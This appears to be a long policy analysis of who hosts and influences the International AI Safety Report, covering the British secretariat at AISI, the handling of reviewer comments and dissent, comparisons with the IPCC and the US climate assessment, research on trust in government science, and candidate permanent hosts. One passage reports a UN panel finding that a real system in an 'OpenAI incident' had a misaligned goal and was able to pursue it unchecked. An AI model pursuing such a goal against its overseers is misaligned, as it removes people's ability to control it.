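At first the Report had few reviewers. *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) explains that the interim edition drew only on the writers, the senior advisers and a few outside experts and civil-society groups. The team excluded companies to avoid conflicts of interest. In the acknowledgements, the secretariat thanks five British organisations for their support and comments. One is AISI, so the host institute both ran the review and commented on the draft. AISI's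 comments may well have been useful, since few others had tested the latest models, but the acknowledgements do not describe them.

The group of reviewers has since grown. After the interim edition, Bengio invited companies and civil society to send evidence to a DSIT email address. For the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues list groups from Kenya, India and Türkiye among the reviewers, along with about 70 people who read parts of it informally. The four outside British organisations from 2024 are still on the list, but AISI is not.

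Admitting companies to the review created a new difficulty, because AISI staff organise it and AISI depends on the voluntary cooperation of several firms that now comment on drafts. An official handling OpenAI's comments may sit near a colleague who needs early access to OpenAI's next model. Nothing suggests that the staff favour the companies' comments, and the writers decide what to do with them.

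The Expert Advisory Panel sees a consolidated draft. For the 2026 edition, its members gave only technical feedback, and the panel does not endorse any particular policy. Under the UK government's 2024 rules, the panel also receives a near-final version after the secretariat collates its comments and the chair rules on any disputes. A member who still disagrees can have the disagreement noted in a footnote or an appendix.

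The rules do not require anyone to reply to a panel member's comment or to publish it. If a comment had no effect, the member could not tell from the near-final version whether Bengio had rejected it or had never seen it. But the member could ask him, because Bengio chairs the panel's meetings and the staff cannot control what members say to him there.

Only panel members have a right to have their dissent noted. A writer who objected to a late edit by an official could resign or complain publicly, but the rules give writers no space in the Report to object. The rules on disputes formally expired after the 2025 edition. The 2026 edition went through a similar review, but its contents list has no section for differing views. Perhaps nobody dissented, or a footnote was enough to record any dissent.

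Under the 2024 rules, the chair decides the final wording, whereas Bengio and colleagues write that the 2026 writing team "jointly had full discretion" under his leadership. If so, a host that wanted to change a finding would have to persuade more people. In his foreword to the interim edition, Bengio wrote that it had been important to him that the UK agreed to the scientists' "complete independence", which suggests he had raised the matter with the government. The assurance covers the Report's writers, but he does not mention the staff who sort the comments.

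### The Irish dissent

The one known dissent came from Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's member of the panel and then deputy director general of Science Foundation Ireland, a state research funder. Shortly before the interim edition came out, however, he said the project would be crucial to avoiding a late "scramble" to regulate AI, according to Business Post's *UK-led AI risk report will avoid ‘late scramble’ on safety*.

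The interim edition nevertheless has a page headed "Differing views", with two entries, both from Seoighe. In the first, he objects that the general tone is "excessively negative". He accepts that the text describes the future of AI as undecided, but worries that the language could make the outlook for humanity seem bleak whatever anyone does, and that this could weaken the report's effect on policymakers.

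In the second entry, Seoighe asked for future editions to assess how generative AI affects the information people receive, education and democratic processes, using social as well as technical evidence. He also asked them to cover regulatory approaches that could reduce these risks. He wanted the Report to discuss human-rights assessments carried out before developers build and release a system, and called their absence a significant omission.

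The entries show that the right to dissent was real, since a British ministry published a complaint about the tone of a report that its own institute listed among its products. But the entries are brief and in the third person ("Noted concern that..."), like minutes of a meeting, so Seoighe may have said much more.

The other 31 panel members noted no disagreement, which is weak evidence that they had none. Some had probably secured the changes they wanted through ordinary comments, and others may have thought it undiplomatic to publish an objection or had too little time to write one.

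The report's negative tone, which Seoighe objected to, does not show that the host left the text alone, because the host had reasons to want either a gentler or a more worrying report. DSIT's job included promoting AI, which gave it a reason to prefer a gentler tone. But the same government had made AI safety a diplomatic cause at Bletchley, and a worrying report helped to justify the summit.

A right to dissent is also a poor way to detect interference by a host. Members can object only to what they see in the draft or to a gap they notice. If an official had persuaded the writers to drop a paragraph before the panel received the draft, the members would probably never have known.

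The dissent seems to have had some effect. In Silicon Republic's *‘The stakes are high’* (2025), Seoighe said Ireland had objected to the treatment of human rights in earlier drafts and that "the team in the UK" had dealt with this in later versions. Susan Leavy, an AI ethicist at University College Dublin, had joined the core writing group. Seoighe did not repeat his complaint about tone and said the Report's job was to ask what could go wrong.

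Seoighe credits the team in the UK, although the interim edition's lead writer and scientific coordinator both worked outside the British government. He may have been speaking loosely, or he may have been describing the process as a panel member experiences it, in which the secretariat receives an objection and comes back with new wording.

A noted dissent does not bind the people who plan the next edition, and Ireland's success was partly temporary. In the narrower 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues name human rights among the "broader concerns" they leave mainly to other assessments, and Leavy is a senior adviser instead of a writer.

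### The host's links to the finished text

| Link | Where it appears | What it gives the host |
|---|---|---|
| Crown ownership | Interim edition, second Key Update and 2026 edition | The copyright |
| Government report number | Interim edition (DSIT 2024/009) | A place for the text in the ministry's research series |
| Contact address at DSIT | Interim and 2026 editions | First sight of enquiries and, in 2024, of evidence from outside |
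| Openness "subject to" government confidentiality | 2024 rules | A reason to keep parts of the process private |
| Minister's foreword | Interim, 2025 and 2026 editions | Space to present the findings in its own way |

Crown ownership means that the British state holds the copyright. The interim edition is labelled "Crown copyright", which in British law covers work by ministers and civil servants. The 2026 edition is labelled "Crown owned", the usual term for work that others wrote and then assigned to the state. The newer label fits better, since the lead writers are not civil servants.

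Copyright ownership matters most before publication. The copyright holder decides whether to release a text and could in principle sue a writer who published the draft without permission. The writers could still present the same findings in new words, because copyright protects wording, not facts. The 2024 rules specify who decides the final wording but not who decides whether to publish it. The UK controlled both the copyright and the website, so it was well placed to hold back an early edition, though a long delay would have broken the publication schedule in the same rules. It could not have done so quietly, because panel members from 30 countries had the near-final text.

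The government has much less control after publication because it releases the Report under the Open Government Licence. Anyone may copy, translate, adapt or sell the text without paying, as long as they credit the source and do not imply official endorsement. The licence is perpetual, so the government cannot later revoke it for an edition it has published. The second Key Update and the 2026 edition are also on arXiv, an American repository of research papers, and would remain there if the British web pages were deleted.

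The licence does not cover unpublished drafts, government logos or third-party material. The government, a company or a campaign group could issue an amended version of an old edition of the Report, but none of them could honestly present it as the work of Bengio and the original writers.

The confidentiality exception limits the promise of an open process but does not permit anyone to cut a finding. The interim edition relied on published sources, and Pouget and colleagues criticised it for having no way to use classified or company data, so the text should contain few secrets. The exception is more likely to affect the records of the review. A government could cite it when refusing to release comments and earlier drafts, which would show whether officials had changed anything.

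Ministers' forewords are the only part of the Report that politicians openly write. In the first, Michelle Donelan praised the "Bletchley Effect", her term for what the summit had achieved by bringing experts together. In 2026 Narayan wrote that a shared understanding of AI would "build trust, enable adoption" and help to deliver prosperity. Vaishnaw, the Indian minister, called fair access to computing power and data essential. These are political messages in a report that makes no policy recommendations, but readers can easily tell a signed foreword from a finding. Britain, as host, has the advantage of a ministerial foreword in all three editions, while France and India have had one each.

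### The move away from gov.uk

The interim edition and the first full edition came out on gov.uk, the British government's website. In May 2024 the AI Security Institute announced that "we published" the interim edition. Ali also attributed the full edition to the government, calling it a "U.K. government report" in *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety*, even though the article was about academics who had contributed to it.

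The Report later got its own website. The UK government's page for the 2025 edition is now marked as withdrawn and directs readers to the new site for updates and future reports. On gov.uk, "withdrawn" usually means that a page is out of date, and this one still lists the report and its translated summaries. The move probably happened around October 2025, since the government's page for the interim edition, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, gained a link to the new site on 22 October, a week after the first Key Update.

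The new address makes the Report look less like a government publication, but the notice does not identify who runs the site or who would maintain it if the UK stopped hosting the secretariat. The UK government still owned the copyright in the second Key Update, published the following month, and the 2026 edition directs enquiries to DSIT.

The announcement of the 2026 edition was a clearer break. The UK government issued the press release for the first full edition in January 2025. The February 2026 release came from Montreal, and PR Newswire distributed it for the Office of the Chair. It quotes Bengio before Narayan and mentions the UK's role only in the last paragraph.

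This gives the chair a way to reach the press without the help of British officials. If a minister tried to delay an edition, Bengio's office could announce that it was finished or explain who was holding it up. An office with an established channel can do this faster and with more authority than he could by calling a journalist himself. The change probably protects the Report from a hostile host more than the new web address does.

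### Line-by-line approval

Governments have far more formal power over the wording of IPCC reports. IPCC authors first have to agree among themselves. Bommasani (2025), a computer scientist who has helped to write the Report since its interim edition, notes in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* that IPCC working groups reach agreement through debate, without voting. Where the evidence is uncertain, they use standard terms tied to numerical scales of likelihood. They can also describe rival interpretations, and the reports attach dissenting comments from authors and reviewers.

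The IPCC's member governments review the summary for policymakers line by line and must approve it before publication. Delegates can ask for a sentence to be softened, clarified or deleted. The underlying chapters don't go through this line-by-line review, so specialists can check there what the scientists wrote at greater length, but most ministers will read no more than the summary.

Governments find it harder to reject a sentence they have already approved. Pouget and colleagues credit governments' involvement with carrying IPCC findings directly into national and international policy. They also warn that political interests can dilute the findings, especially where the science is uncertain, as with the likelihood of future scenarios. Critics have accused the IPCC of making its predictions too optimistic for the sake of compromise. A report on advanced AI would be more vulnerable to this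 problem because much of it would concern risks for which there is little data.

IPBES spreads governments' influence over more of the process. Member governments help set the objectives, scope and outline of an assessment at the start. They also approve the summary at the end, but usually examine it in less detail than IPCC delegates do.

The United Nations states that the UN AI Panel's findings are "not subject to UN review or approval", and governments discuss them at the Global Dialogue only after the panel has finished writing. In 2024, Pouget and colleagues had instead recommended that the UN write its report together with member states, as the IPCC does. They feared that a purely scientific UN process might weaken the material on AI risks without winning governments' support. The panel's freedom from approval is a recent promise on an information page, and governments have had little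 time to test it.

The IPCC gives every member government a power over wording that no government, including the UK, has over the Report, even though its UN host makes the IPCC look more independent. British delegates can demand a change to a sentence in an IPCC summary, but for the Report their government can nominate just one of more than 30 advisers, and Bengio can ignore that adviser.

Hosting a secretariat and approving a text are separate powers. WMO employs the IPCC's staff, but the governments in the IPCC's plenary approve the summary. Moving the Report to a UN agency would therefore not introduce line-by-line approval unless the Report's founders also chose to adopt it. The UN AI Panel, for example, is a UN body that does not use line-by-line approval.

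Formal power has the advantage of being visible. A delegation that wants to weaken an IPCC summary has to argue for the change in front of the authors and other governments. A British official who wanted to weaken the Report would have no procedure for doing so, and would have to influence how comments reached the writers or speak privately with the chair. The attempt would be less likely to succeed than a delegate's objection at the IPCC, but outsiders would also be less likely to hear about it.

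### What a national host did in the United States

The US National Climate Assessment shows how far a government can go when it controls the whole process. Unlike the international reports, it is a national assessment that the federal government prepares for the president and Congress. A 1990 law requires a new edition at least every four years. In Climate.us' *A response from former USGCRP leaders* (2026), former heads of the federal programme that produces the assessment describe several rounds of public review. They add that nobody told the fifth edition's authors which science to consider for the report, published in 2023.

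In April 2025 the Trump administration removed the programme's federal staff and ended its contract with ICF, the consulting firm that supported the assessment, according to Scientific American. Later that month it dismissed the sixth edition's authors, about 400 volunteers according to WBHM's *White House dismisses authors of major climate report*.

By 30 June, the published editions had disappeared from federal websites, with no explanation and no referral to another source, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *National Climate Assessments Removed from Federal Websites*. NASA said it had no legal obligation to host the site's data and the programme had already met its duties under the law, according to LAist's *Why the federal government is making climate data disappear*. The law does require the government to submit each assessment to the president and Congress, which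 is a weaker duty than keeping it online for everyone.

In 2026 the administration rebuilt the programme under new leadership. *The administration has a new climate change office* (Waldman, 2026) identifies its head as Matthew Wielicki, a geochemist who often criticises climate science on social media. Wielicki had been asking users of X what the next edition should include, and he told Waldman that he would discuss the work only if the White House allowed it.

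The administration then sought to change the finished 2023 edition. *Trump Administration Moves to Amend National Climate Study* (Pacenza, Stoll and Chernila, 2026) reports that on 25 August the administration proposed adding caveats that describe the worst-case climate projections as "implausible", but none for the projections at the other extreme, which assume very deep cuts in emissions.

The proposal had some scientific basis. UN scientists had said earlier in the year that a worst-case scenario was not plausible, according to SEJ's *Trump Administration Proposes Changes To Biden-Era Climate Report* (2026). Correcting an old assessment can be reasonable, particularly if the original authors or an independent panel do it. In this case the government was choosing which passages needed correcting, and it had already dismissed the next edition's authors. Experts quoted in Climate.us' *Climate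 experts respond to the government's plan* (2026) questioned whether the amendment was necessary, was objective, and followed the federal rules for influential scientific assessments.

However, the government could not erase the earlier work. Copies of the 2023 edition remained on other websites, according to WBHM's *The White House took down the nation's top climate report*. SEJ's *After Trump Scraps Key Climate Report, Scientists Plow Ahead Anyway* (2026) reports that some of the dismissed authors decided to continue outside the government. They can still publish good science, but without the official status that made the assessment a standard reference for state and local planners.

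There is no documented case of the UK government dismissing the Report's writers, deleting an edition or proposing to rewrite one. When it withdrew the gov.uk page for the 2025 edition, it told readers where to find the Report instead.

The Report also has some protections that the American assessment lacked. Its chair has his own press office, and experts from more than 30 countries and organisations see the draft. But no law requires the UK to produce the Report. The American law did not prevent the dismissals, so a British one might not help much, though it would give someone grounds to sue.

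A British government that turned against the Report would find it easier to cut staff and funding, as the US did, than to change a finished text, as the US proposed. Amending an old edition would achieve little, because the original would still be online and Bengio would almost certainly object in public.

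## Whether the host affects trust in the Report

Even if the UK never changes a word of the Report, officials in other countries may suspect that it has and give the findings less weight. The available evidence on how often this happens comes from research on how people judge government science and from what governments have done about the Report and the UN AI Panel.

### Credibility, relevance and legitimacy

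In 2003 David Cash and colleagues published a study of more than 30 cases in which scientific knowledge was meant to inform decisions. According to the summary in *Volcano alert level systems*, they found that using such knowledge effectively depends on three linked conditions: the science must be credible, it must be relevant to the people who need it, and both the information and the process behind it must be legitimate. Legitimacy roughly means that people see the process as fair to those with a stake in it. Other researchers have since used the same criteria, for example in *Scientific Advisory Committees at the World Health Organization*.

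A British host probably does little harm to the Report's scientific credibility, which comes mainly from Bengio and the writers. It may even have made the Report more relevant, since the UK tied it to the summits. The weak point is legitimacy, because an official in Brasília could accept every technical claim in the Report and still object that another country's government had decided who would run it.

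Governments can be involved in an assessment without undermining trust in it. Bommasani argues that the IPCC's credibility starts with governments' deep involvement in choosing experts and setting the scope, as long as the scientists stay independent. But the IPCC involves all its member governments on the same terms, whereas one government plays a much larger role in the Report than the others.

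Cash's framework helps to sort the objections to a host, but it can't tell us how much trust a particular host costs.

### Experiments and surveys on government science

No published experiment seems to have tested how readers react to the Report's host. The closest research measures how members of the public, mostly Americans, judge science when a government agency takes part or employs the scientists.

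Besley, McCright and colleagues (2017), in *Perceived conflict of interest in health science partnerships*, described a proposed study of trans fats in food to 526 American adults. The researchers randomly varied who would carry out the study, using all 15 combinations of the food company Kellogg's, Purdue University, the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Union of Concerned Scientists, an NGO. Participants rated on a seven-point scale how fair the research would be, and then rated whether people and the government should use the results.

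Including the CDC changed the fairness rating by 0.02 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Including Kellogg's lowered it by 0.92 points. A second experiment, with 627 people, was about genetically modified grain, and the government partner was the Food and Drug Administration. Including the agency again made almost no difference (0.03 points), while including Kellogg's lowered the rating by 0.73.

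These results count against the idea that people automatically discount research because a government is involved, but they don't apply directly to the Report. The researchers deliberately chose organisations that people in a pre-test had viewed more favourably than similar ones. The participants were also judging agencies of their own government, whereas a Kenyan official reading a report organised in London is judging a foreign one.

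There is some evidence that Americans prefer university scientists to government scientists as advisers. *Public perception of scientists* (Sonmez, Makarovs and Allum, 2023) reports a March 2020 experiment in which 1,005 American adults saw five pairs of invented scientists and chose which of each pair they would want as an adviser to local government. The profiles varied at random in employer, field, sex and race, so the researchers could estimate the effect of each separately. Participants were 9 percentage points more likely to choose a university scientist than a government one. That preference appeared only among Democrats, and the effect of the employer shrank when the profiles also gave the scientists' political party.

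The Report should do reasonably well by this standard, because its writers work mostly at universities and nonprofits. Only some of the staff are civil servants. But one article about the 2025 edition called it a "U.K. government report", and readers who think of it that way may not distinguish its writers from the government.

British people may be more suspicious of government scientists than Americans are. *A review of the key issues associated with the commercialization of biobanks* cites a 2013 survey for the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, in which 66 percent of UK respondents trusted university scientists completely or a great deal, compared with 34 percent for government scientists and 32 percent for industry scientists. But regular surveys in Australia have found high trust in government research organisations. The wording of the questions could explain part of the difference,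 because "government scientists" may make people think of politicians, while "research organisations" makes them think of laboratories.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which argues for outside audits of AI companies, cites polling that suggests Americans would rather have independent experts evaluate AI systems than have the government test them directly. The Report falls somewhere between the two, because independent experts write it and a government office runs most of the process.

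Critics could also use the host to discredit the Report. In experiments reported in *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims*, participants became less favourable to a scientist's claim after reading that the scientist had a conflict of interest, but not after reading allegations of sloppy work or a poor education. If officials react the same way, a government that dislikes a finding in the Report could undermine it by pointing out who employs the secretariat, without finding an error in it. The same paper mentions a conflicting study, in which the quality of a researcher's methods affected credibility much more than the source of funding did.

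The research therefore suggests that government scientists lose a little trust among some groups, and that companies lose more, and more consistently. None of it measures the reactions of foreign officials, who are the Report's main audience. Researchers could test this directly by giving officials in twenty countries the same chapter, telling half of them that British civil servants ran the process and the other half that UN staff did, and comparing how far each group believed the chapter.

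### What governments did

Governments' behaviour is more direct evidence, though there is little of it. The United States supported the 2025 edition, which named its Department of Commerce. When the 2026 edition came out, Bengio confirmed that the US had commented on earlier versions of it but declined to sign the final one. The Department of Commerce did not respond to a request for comment, so it is unclear whether the administration disliked the content or was simply withdrawing from international projects.

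The UK is a poor explanation for this change because it hosted both editions, whereas the American government changed. The 2025 edition came out nine days after Donald Trump took office, so the US must have arranged most of its participation under Joe Biden. By the 2026 edition, the Trump administration had ordered withdrawal from 66 international organisations, including the IPCC.

No other government seems to have followed. The UK government counted 30 nominating countries for the 2025 edition, and Bengio and colleagues list 29 for 2026. American researchers and companies also stayed involved. At least ten of the 2026 edition's writers work at American institutions, and Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all reviewed it.

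The US then opposed the UN's alternative as well. On 12 February 2026, nine days after the Report came out, the General Assembly voted on the 40 proposed members of the UN AI Panel. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*, 117 countries voted in favour, two voted against and two abstained. The US representative, whose country had requested the recorded vote, objected "with sovereignty in mind" and called the panel and the related Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The Pioneer's *UN panel on impact of artificial intelligence* reported that China and Russia voted in favour.

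| Government | The Report's 2026 edition | Vote on the UN AI Panel's members |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Commented on drafts but declined to back the final text | Against |
| China | Nominated an adviser | In favour |
| Ukraine | Nominated an adviser | Abstained |
| Russia | No nominee | In favour |
| Paraguay | No nominee | Against |
| Tunisia | No nominee | Abstained |

The host's identity is unlikely to be the main reason for the American refusal. The US is a close British ally, so distrust of Britain would be more likely to keep China away, but China stayed and the US left. The US also voted against a panel that Britain doesn't host.

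However, the US objected to the UN panel partly because it was a UN panel, so the host did matter in that case. It could have had a different, unstated objection to the UK. The two refusals suggest that moving the Report to the UN would not have won this administration's support, but they don't show that it was indifferent to the host. Its position on the UN panel was not fixed either, since it had let the resolution creating the panel pass by consensus in August 2025.

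China's participation is also weaker evidence of trust than it looks. A nominee sees the draft early and can comment on it, and sending a nominee does not imply that the government endorses anything. A government might even take part because it distrusts the British secretariat.

The countries on the panel are not a fair sample of opinion either, because most were represented at Bletchley and so had already accepted a British invitation. Russia has no nominee, but this is little evidence of its view of the host, because it was not at Bletchley and the UK may not have offered it a seat. The governments most likely to object to a British secretariat may never have had an adviser on the panel, so they could not have shown their objection by withdrawing one.

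Ukraine's abstention shows that moving to the UN can create distrust of its own. A wider membership can make an assessment more legitimate for some governments but less independent in the eyes of others. Ukraine supported the UN panel's creation but had "serious reservations" about the expert Russia had nominated. Its representative said this person had close links with Russian institutions, including through managing a leading state-owned bank, and warned of a possible conflict of interest. Ukraine also has a nominee on the Report's panel, which does not have this problem.

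There is only one clear refusal, and no stated reason for it, so these cases can rule out little more than the simplest claim, that the US left because Britain runs the secretariat. They can't show whether officials in the other 29 countries quietly discount the Report.

### Objections to AISI as the host

Some objections to the current arrangement would apply to any national host. Others concern AISI in particular, because of its work with companies, its own research and the policies of the government it serves.

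The AI Security Institute (AISI) says it works with AI developers, and its website announces a new research memorandum of understanding with Google DeepMind, which also reviewed the 2026 edition of the Report. AISI relies on such companies' voluntary cooperation. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warned in November 2026 that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee any action when AISI's safety assessment differs from a company's.

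Based on the experimental evidence, these ties could damage trust more than AISI's place in government does. However, Kellogg's was a full partner in the imaginary research. Google DeepMind has a weaker connection to the Report, through its agreement with the host and its comments on drafts, and many readers will never hear of these ties.

The natural reply is that Bengio and the writers have full discretion over the text, and AISI's agreements don't bind them. Besley and colleagues' results also give some support to the idea that outside contributors increase trust. In their first experiment, people gave research by Kellogg's alone a fairness rating of 3.64, but 4.56 when all three other partners were also involved, not far below the 4.91 for the CDC alone. The second experiment showed a similar rise, from 3.95 to 4.80, but it was not statistically significant. The more than 100 experts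 who contributed to the Report might similarly reassure readers who know about them.

AISI's own research raises a different problem because it covers some of the same subjects as the Report. AISI has published a large study of how AI models persuade people, and the Report's 2026 edition has a section on influence and manipulation. AISI has also compared the hacking abilities of open-weight models, which anyone can download, with those of the leading closed models. Both open-weight models named in the summary of that comparison, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, are Chinese. If the next edition uses the comparison, Chinese readers will see a British government body rating Chinese products in a report whose secretariat it runs.

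This is more serious the more a passage relies on AISI. It matters more for a result from a model that only AISI could test than for a finding that several university teams have reproduced. Nobody seems to have published a count of how often the Report cites AISI, but anyone could make one from the Report's public reference list.

The published names provide a partial answer. None of the 33 writers credited in the 2026 edition gives AISI as an affiliation, so the people who weigh AISI's results work elsewhere. The companies whose models AISI tests also review the drafts and would have every reason to challenge a weak result. And the edition contains a finding that is awkward for a testing institute, namely that reliable safety testing before release has become harder. (A cynic could reply that harder testing is also an argument for a bigger AISI.)

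Publishing the writers' names also gives critics something to use against the Report. One of the writers, Nicole Wheeler, works at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds research. Matt Clifford, ARIA's chair and a former AI adviser to the prime minister, took a global lobbying role at Anthropic in 2026. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, called this a "clear conflict of interest" in the letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), addressed to Narayan. The letter does not mention the Report, and Clifford's job is not evidence about Wheeler's work. But someone who wanted to discredit the Report could easily connect the two, and a reader would need time to see how little the connection means.

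The objection about growth policy is also factually accurate. The UK government now has AISI and AI strategy in the same department, and Jade Leung had already worked on both. Until September 2026, she was the prime minister's adviser on AI and AISI's chief technology officer. In the Cabinet Office announcement of Leung's new role, Narayan thanked her for building AISI and for establishing AI Growth Zones, areas the government has chosen for new data centres.

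It is less clear what a host with a growth policy would want from the Report. A government seeking investment might prefer a reassuring text. But the Commons business committee argues that AI will not spread through the economy unless people trust it, and a Report that readers believed ministers had softened would not build that trust. The committee also thinks Britain could earn money by exporting services that test and certify AI systems. That industry would benefit from a Report that gave the risks serious attention.

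The main reply is again that the writers have discretion over the content, and the 2026 text offers some support for it. Bengio and colleagues state that most risk management by AI companies remains voluntary. The UK had promised but not introduced legislation on the most powerful developers, so a host that wanted to spare the government embarrassment would have had reason to tone that passage down.

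All these replies depend on the writers being free to decide. They answer doubts about the secretariat less well, because writers can have full discretion over the text and still know only about the comments that staff pass on.

### Critics and defenders of the UK's role

There is little published criticism of the UK as host. Pouget and colleagues come closest, since they wanted a permanent international home for the Report, but they also praised the secretariat's expertise. Ireland's recorded dissent in 2024 concerned the Report's tone and coverage and did not mention its host.

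Others have treated safety institutes as suitable for this work. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of proposals for AI treaties, notes that many researchers want the Report to continue. It also cites an Oxford Martin School recommendation that safety institutes around the world jointly produce such reports once or twice a year. This would reduce British control but leave the work with government bodies.

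AISI itself gets more attention than the secretariat. In *The UK's AI Security Institute*, Taylor (2026) asks whether AISI is still fit for purpose as calls for regulation grow, and says it is treading a delicate path. The Commons business committee calls AISI an internationally recognised centre of expertise and wants the government to close gaps in the country's AI safety laws. Both are mainly concerned with whether AISI is strong enough to deal with AI companies, not whether it has too much influence over an international report.

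The lack of criticism could mean that most people are content with the arrangement, or that few have noticed it. The press release for the 2026 edition, distributed by PR Newswire, describes the secretariat's job only as "operational support". Governments with doubts may prefer to raise them privately, and many of the researchers who know the process best have worked on the Report or reviewed it.

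The British government has set a demanding standard for this kind of body. At the General Assembly's February vote, the UK's representative said that the UN AI Panel's legitimacy depended on trust in its independence. He urged the new members to "agree between themselves" how to write reports, use evidence and handle differences of opinion, and to publish those procedures. The UK did publish procedures for the Report, but there is little evidence that the advisory panel's members helped write them.

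## Choosing a permanent host and limiting its control

As of early December 2026, nobody has announced a permanent host for the Report, so the UK's interim promise to provide the secretariat, made almost two years ago, still applies. Nobody seems to have announced who will run the secretariat for the next edition either. The last two full editions came out in late January and early February. If the next one follows that pattern, its writers must be nearly finished, and AISI and Mila are presumably still supporting them.

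Canada already has part of the team in Montreal, but there is no sign that it or the host of the next AI summit has offered to take on the rest. A wholly Canadian secretariat would also fit poorly with the promise of an "international" home, and it would put all the staff in the chair's own city.

The UK could raise the matter in 2027, when it holds the G20 presidency. In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee asked for evidence on how the UK could use the presidency to secure a global convention on AI safety. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the UK can lead on this, but only if the US and China take part. Offering to give up the secretariat might help the government win Chinese support for a convention. The presidency could equally make ministers keener to keep a well-known report in London.

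Governments agreed in the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) that no state, company or international organisation could manage all the risks from AI alone. This principle of shared responsibility would support a shared host, but it doesn't oblige anyone to provide one.

### Four criteria and three candidates

In 2024, Pouget and colleagues proposed four criteria for a host. Competence covers resources, connections, expertise and experience. Independence means drawing on many governments and companies without being captured by any of them. Robustness means being able to keep working without distortion when members or funders are in a political or commercial dispute. Global inclusiveness means broad participation, including at least the countries most involved in developing advanced AI.

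They rated three candidates, and described the ratings as initial indications only.

| Candidate | Competence | Independence | Robustness | Global inclusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network of AI safety institutes | Uncertain | Mixed | Strong | Weak |
| OECD | Strong | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |
| International Science Council | Uncertain | Strong | Mixed | Strong |

The institutes' network would have kept the work close to people who test advanced models and spread the cost over several countries. But it had few members, mostly wealthy countries on good terms with each other, and China was not a member.

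The OECD has 38 member countries and has long produced regular expert reports, such as its *Economic Outlook*. It also runs a reporting scheme for AI companies. However, its members decide by consensus, and many other countries see it as a club of rich nations. China has "Key Partner" status but would be unlikely to join the work as an equal.

The International Science Council is a non-governmental organisation whose members include national academies and other scientific bodies. No government employs its staff, so of the three options it would best remove the kind of control the UK has now. Its main weakness is funding, because funders often pay for one project at a time and could decline to pay for the next edition. Pouget and colleagues suggested funding it through a mix of governments and philanthropies to reduce that risk. They also doubted whether the council could deal with AI companies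 from as strong a position as a government body.

In the Scientific Committee on Antarctic Research, one of the council's existing bodies, 46 member states provide the funding and their delegates set the direction, while scientists do the work. But governments have been slow to act on the committee's findings, and they have been negotiating over protected areas in the Southern Ocean since 2002.

The Report could still draw on AISI's knowledge if the secretariat moved. Pouget and colleagues also discuss "trusted intermediaries", organisations that would receive confidential data from AI companies, filter and anonymise it, and pass it to researchers. They thought safety institutes were well placed to do this. AISI could do it for a report hosted by another organisation, although the new staff would still have to trust AISI's filtering.

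### The case against the UN

Pouget and colleagues recommended two separate reports. The UN would work with its member states on a broad report about AI's benefits and risks, over a cycle of several years. Another organisation would host an annual report on advanced AI, and independent academics would control the text.

Besides doubting that the UN could match AISI's expertise, they worried about having one institution run both a political and a scientific process. Staff would be pressured to make the two reports agree, and a dispute among governments over one could delay the other. But if the world could have only one report, they thought a scientific report led by the UN was probably the most viable.

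Pouget and colleagues also thought the UN could conceivably host the annual report by copying UNSCEAR, its committee on atomic radiation. Governments supply that committee with data and review its drafts, but do not approve them. The researchers did not think this would work as well for AI, because radiation science is fairly stable and the committee avoids economic questions and safety standards.

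The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in 2025, looks more like UNSCEAR than the IPCC because governments don't approve its text. In its September brief on the OpenAI incident, the panel found that a real system had met all three conditions that researchers associate with losing control of AI. The system had a misaligned goal, it was capable of pursuing that goal, and its surroundings did not prevent it from doing so. The panel separated this finding from its discussion of what more capable agents might do.

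The argument that a UN body would be too slow or too general is weaker than it was in 2024. The brief came out within months of the incident and covered the sort of subject on which Pouget and colleagues expected the UN to lack depth. However, one brief is much less work than an annual assessment, and the panel may owe some of its depth to Bengio, who might not stay.

The objection about independence has held up better. Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assesses. Giving the secretariat a neutral employer does not prevent such conflicts.

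Merging the Report with the UN panel would save money, and Bengio already leads or co-leads both. But it would leave governments with one source instead of two, and the combined report could end if the General Assembly let the panel's mandate lapse after its 2027 review.

### What became of the institutes' network

The most questionable rating in the table is the "strong" for the network's robustness. Pouget and colleagues gave it because they thought dramatic disagreements were unlikely in a small network that did technical work, but they added that some caution was necessary because the institutes were government bodies.

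Araujo, Fort and Guest described the members at about the same time in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024). They counted seven jurisdictions with a safety institute or something like one. The British institute had about £100 million to last until 2030 and dozens of researchers, while the American one had $10 million for 2024–25 and around a dozen staff. Araujo and Guest also worked on the paper with the ratings.

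The network still exists, but it has dropped "safety" from its name and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. According to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), its members are nine countries and the European Union, and they met in Seoul in July 2026 as they completed their first guide to good practice in testing AI. The US is still a member, although it has withdrawn from dozens of other international bodies.

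The American institute is in worse shape. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and is supposed to be an independent division of the Commerce Department. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) describes the centre as tiny, without a permanent leader and no longer publishing its research.

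There has also been a dispute between members. The White House reportedly asked American developers to withhold new models from AISI for a time, which meant one member's government was obstructing another's institute. Under the definition Pouget and colleagues used, "mixed" now seems a fairer rating than "strong".

The network's survival may be a poor guide to how it would cope as a host. Its members can compare testing methods while their governments are in dispute, because comparing methods rarely embarrasses anyone. A report stating that one member's companies manage risks badly would put the network under more strain.

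Unequal funding is another problem. AISI's budget of £66 million a year is many times what the American institute had in 2024, so a secretariat that formally belonged to the network could easily end up with mostly British staff and funding.

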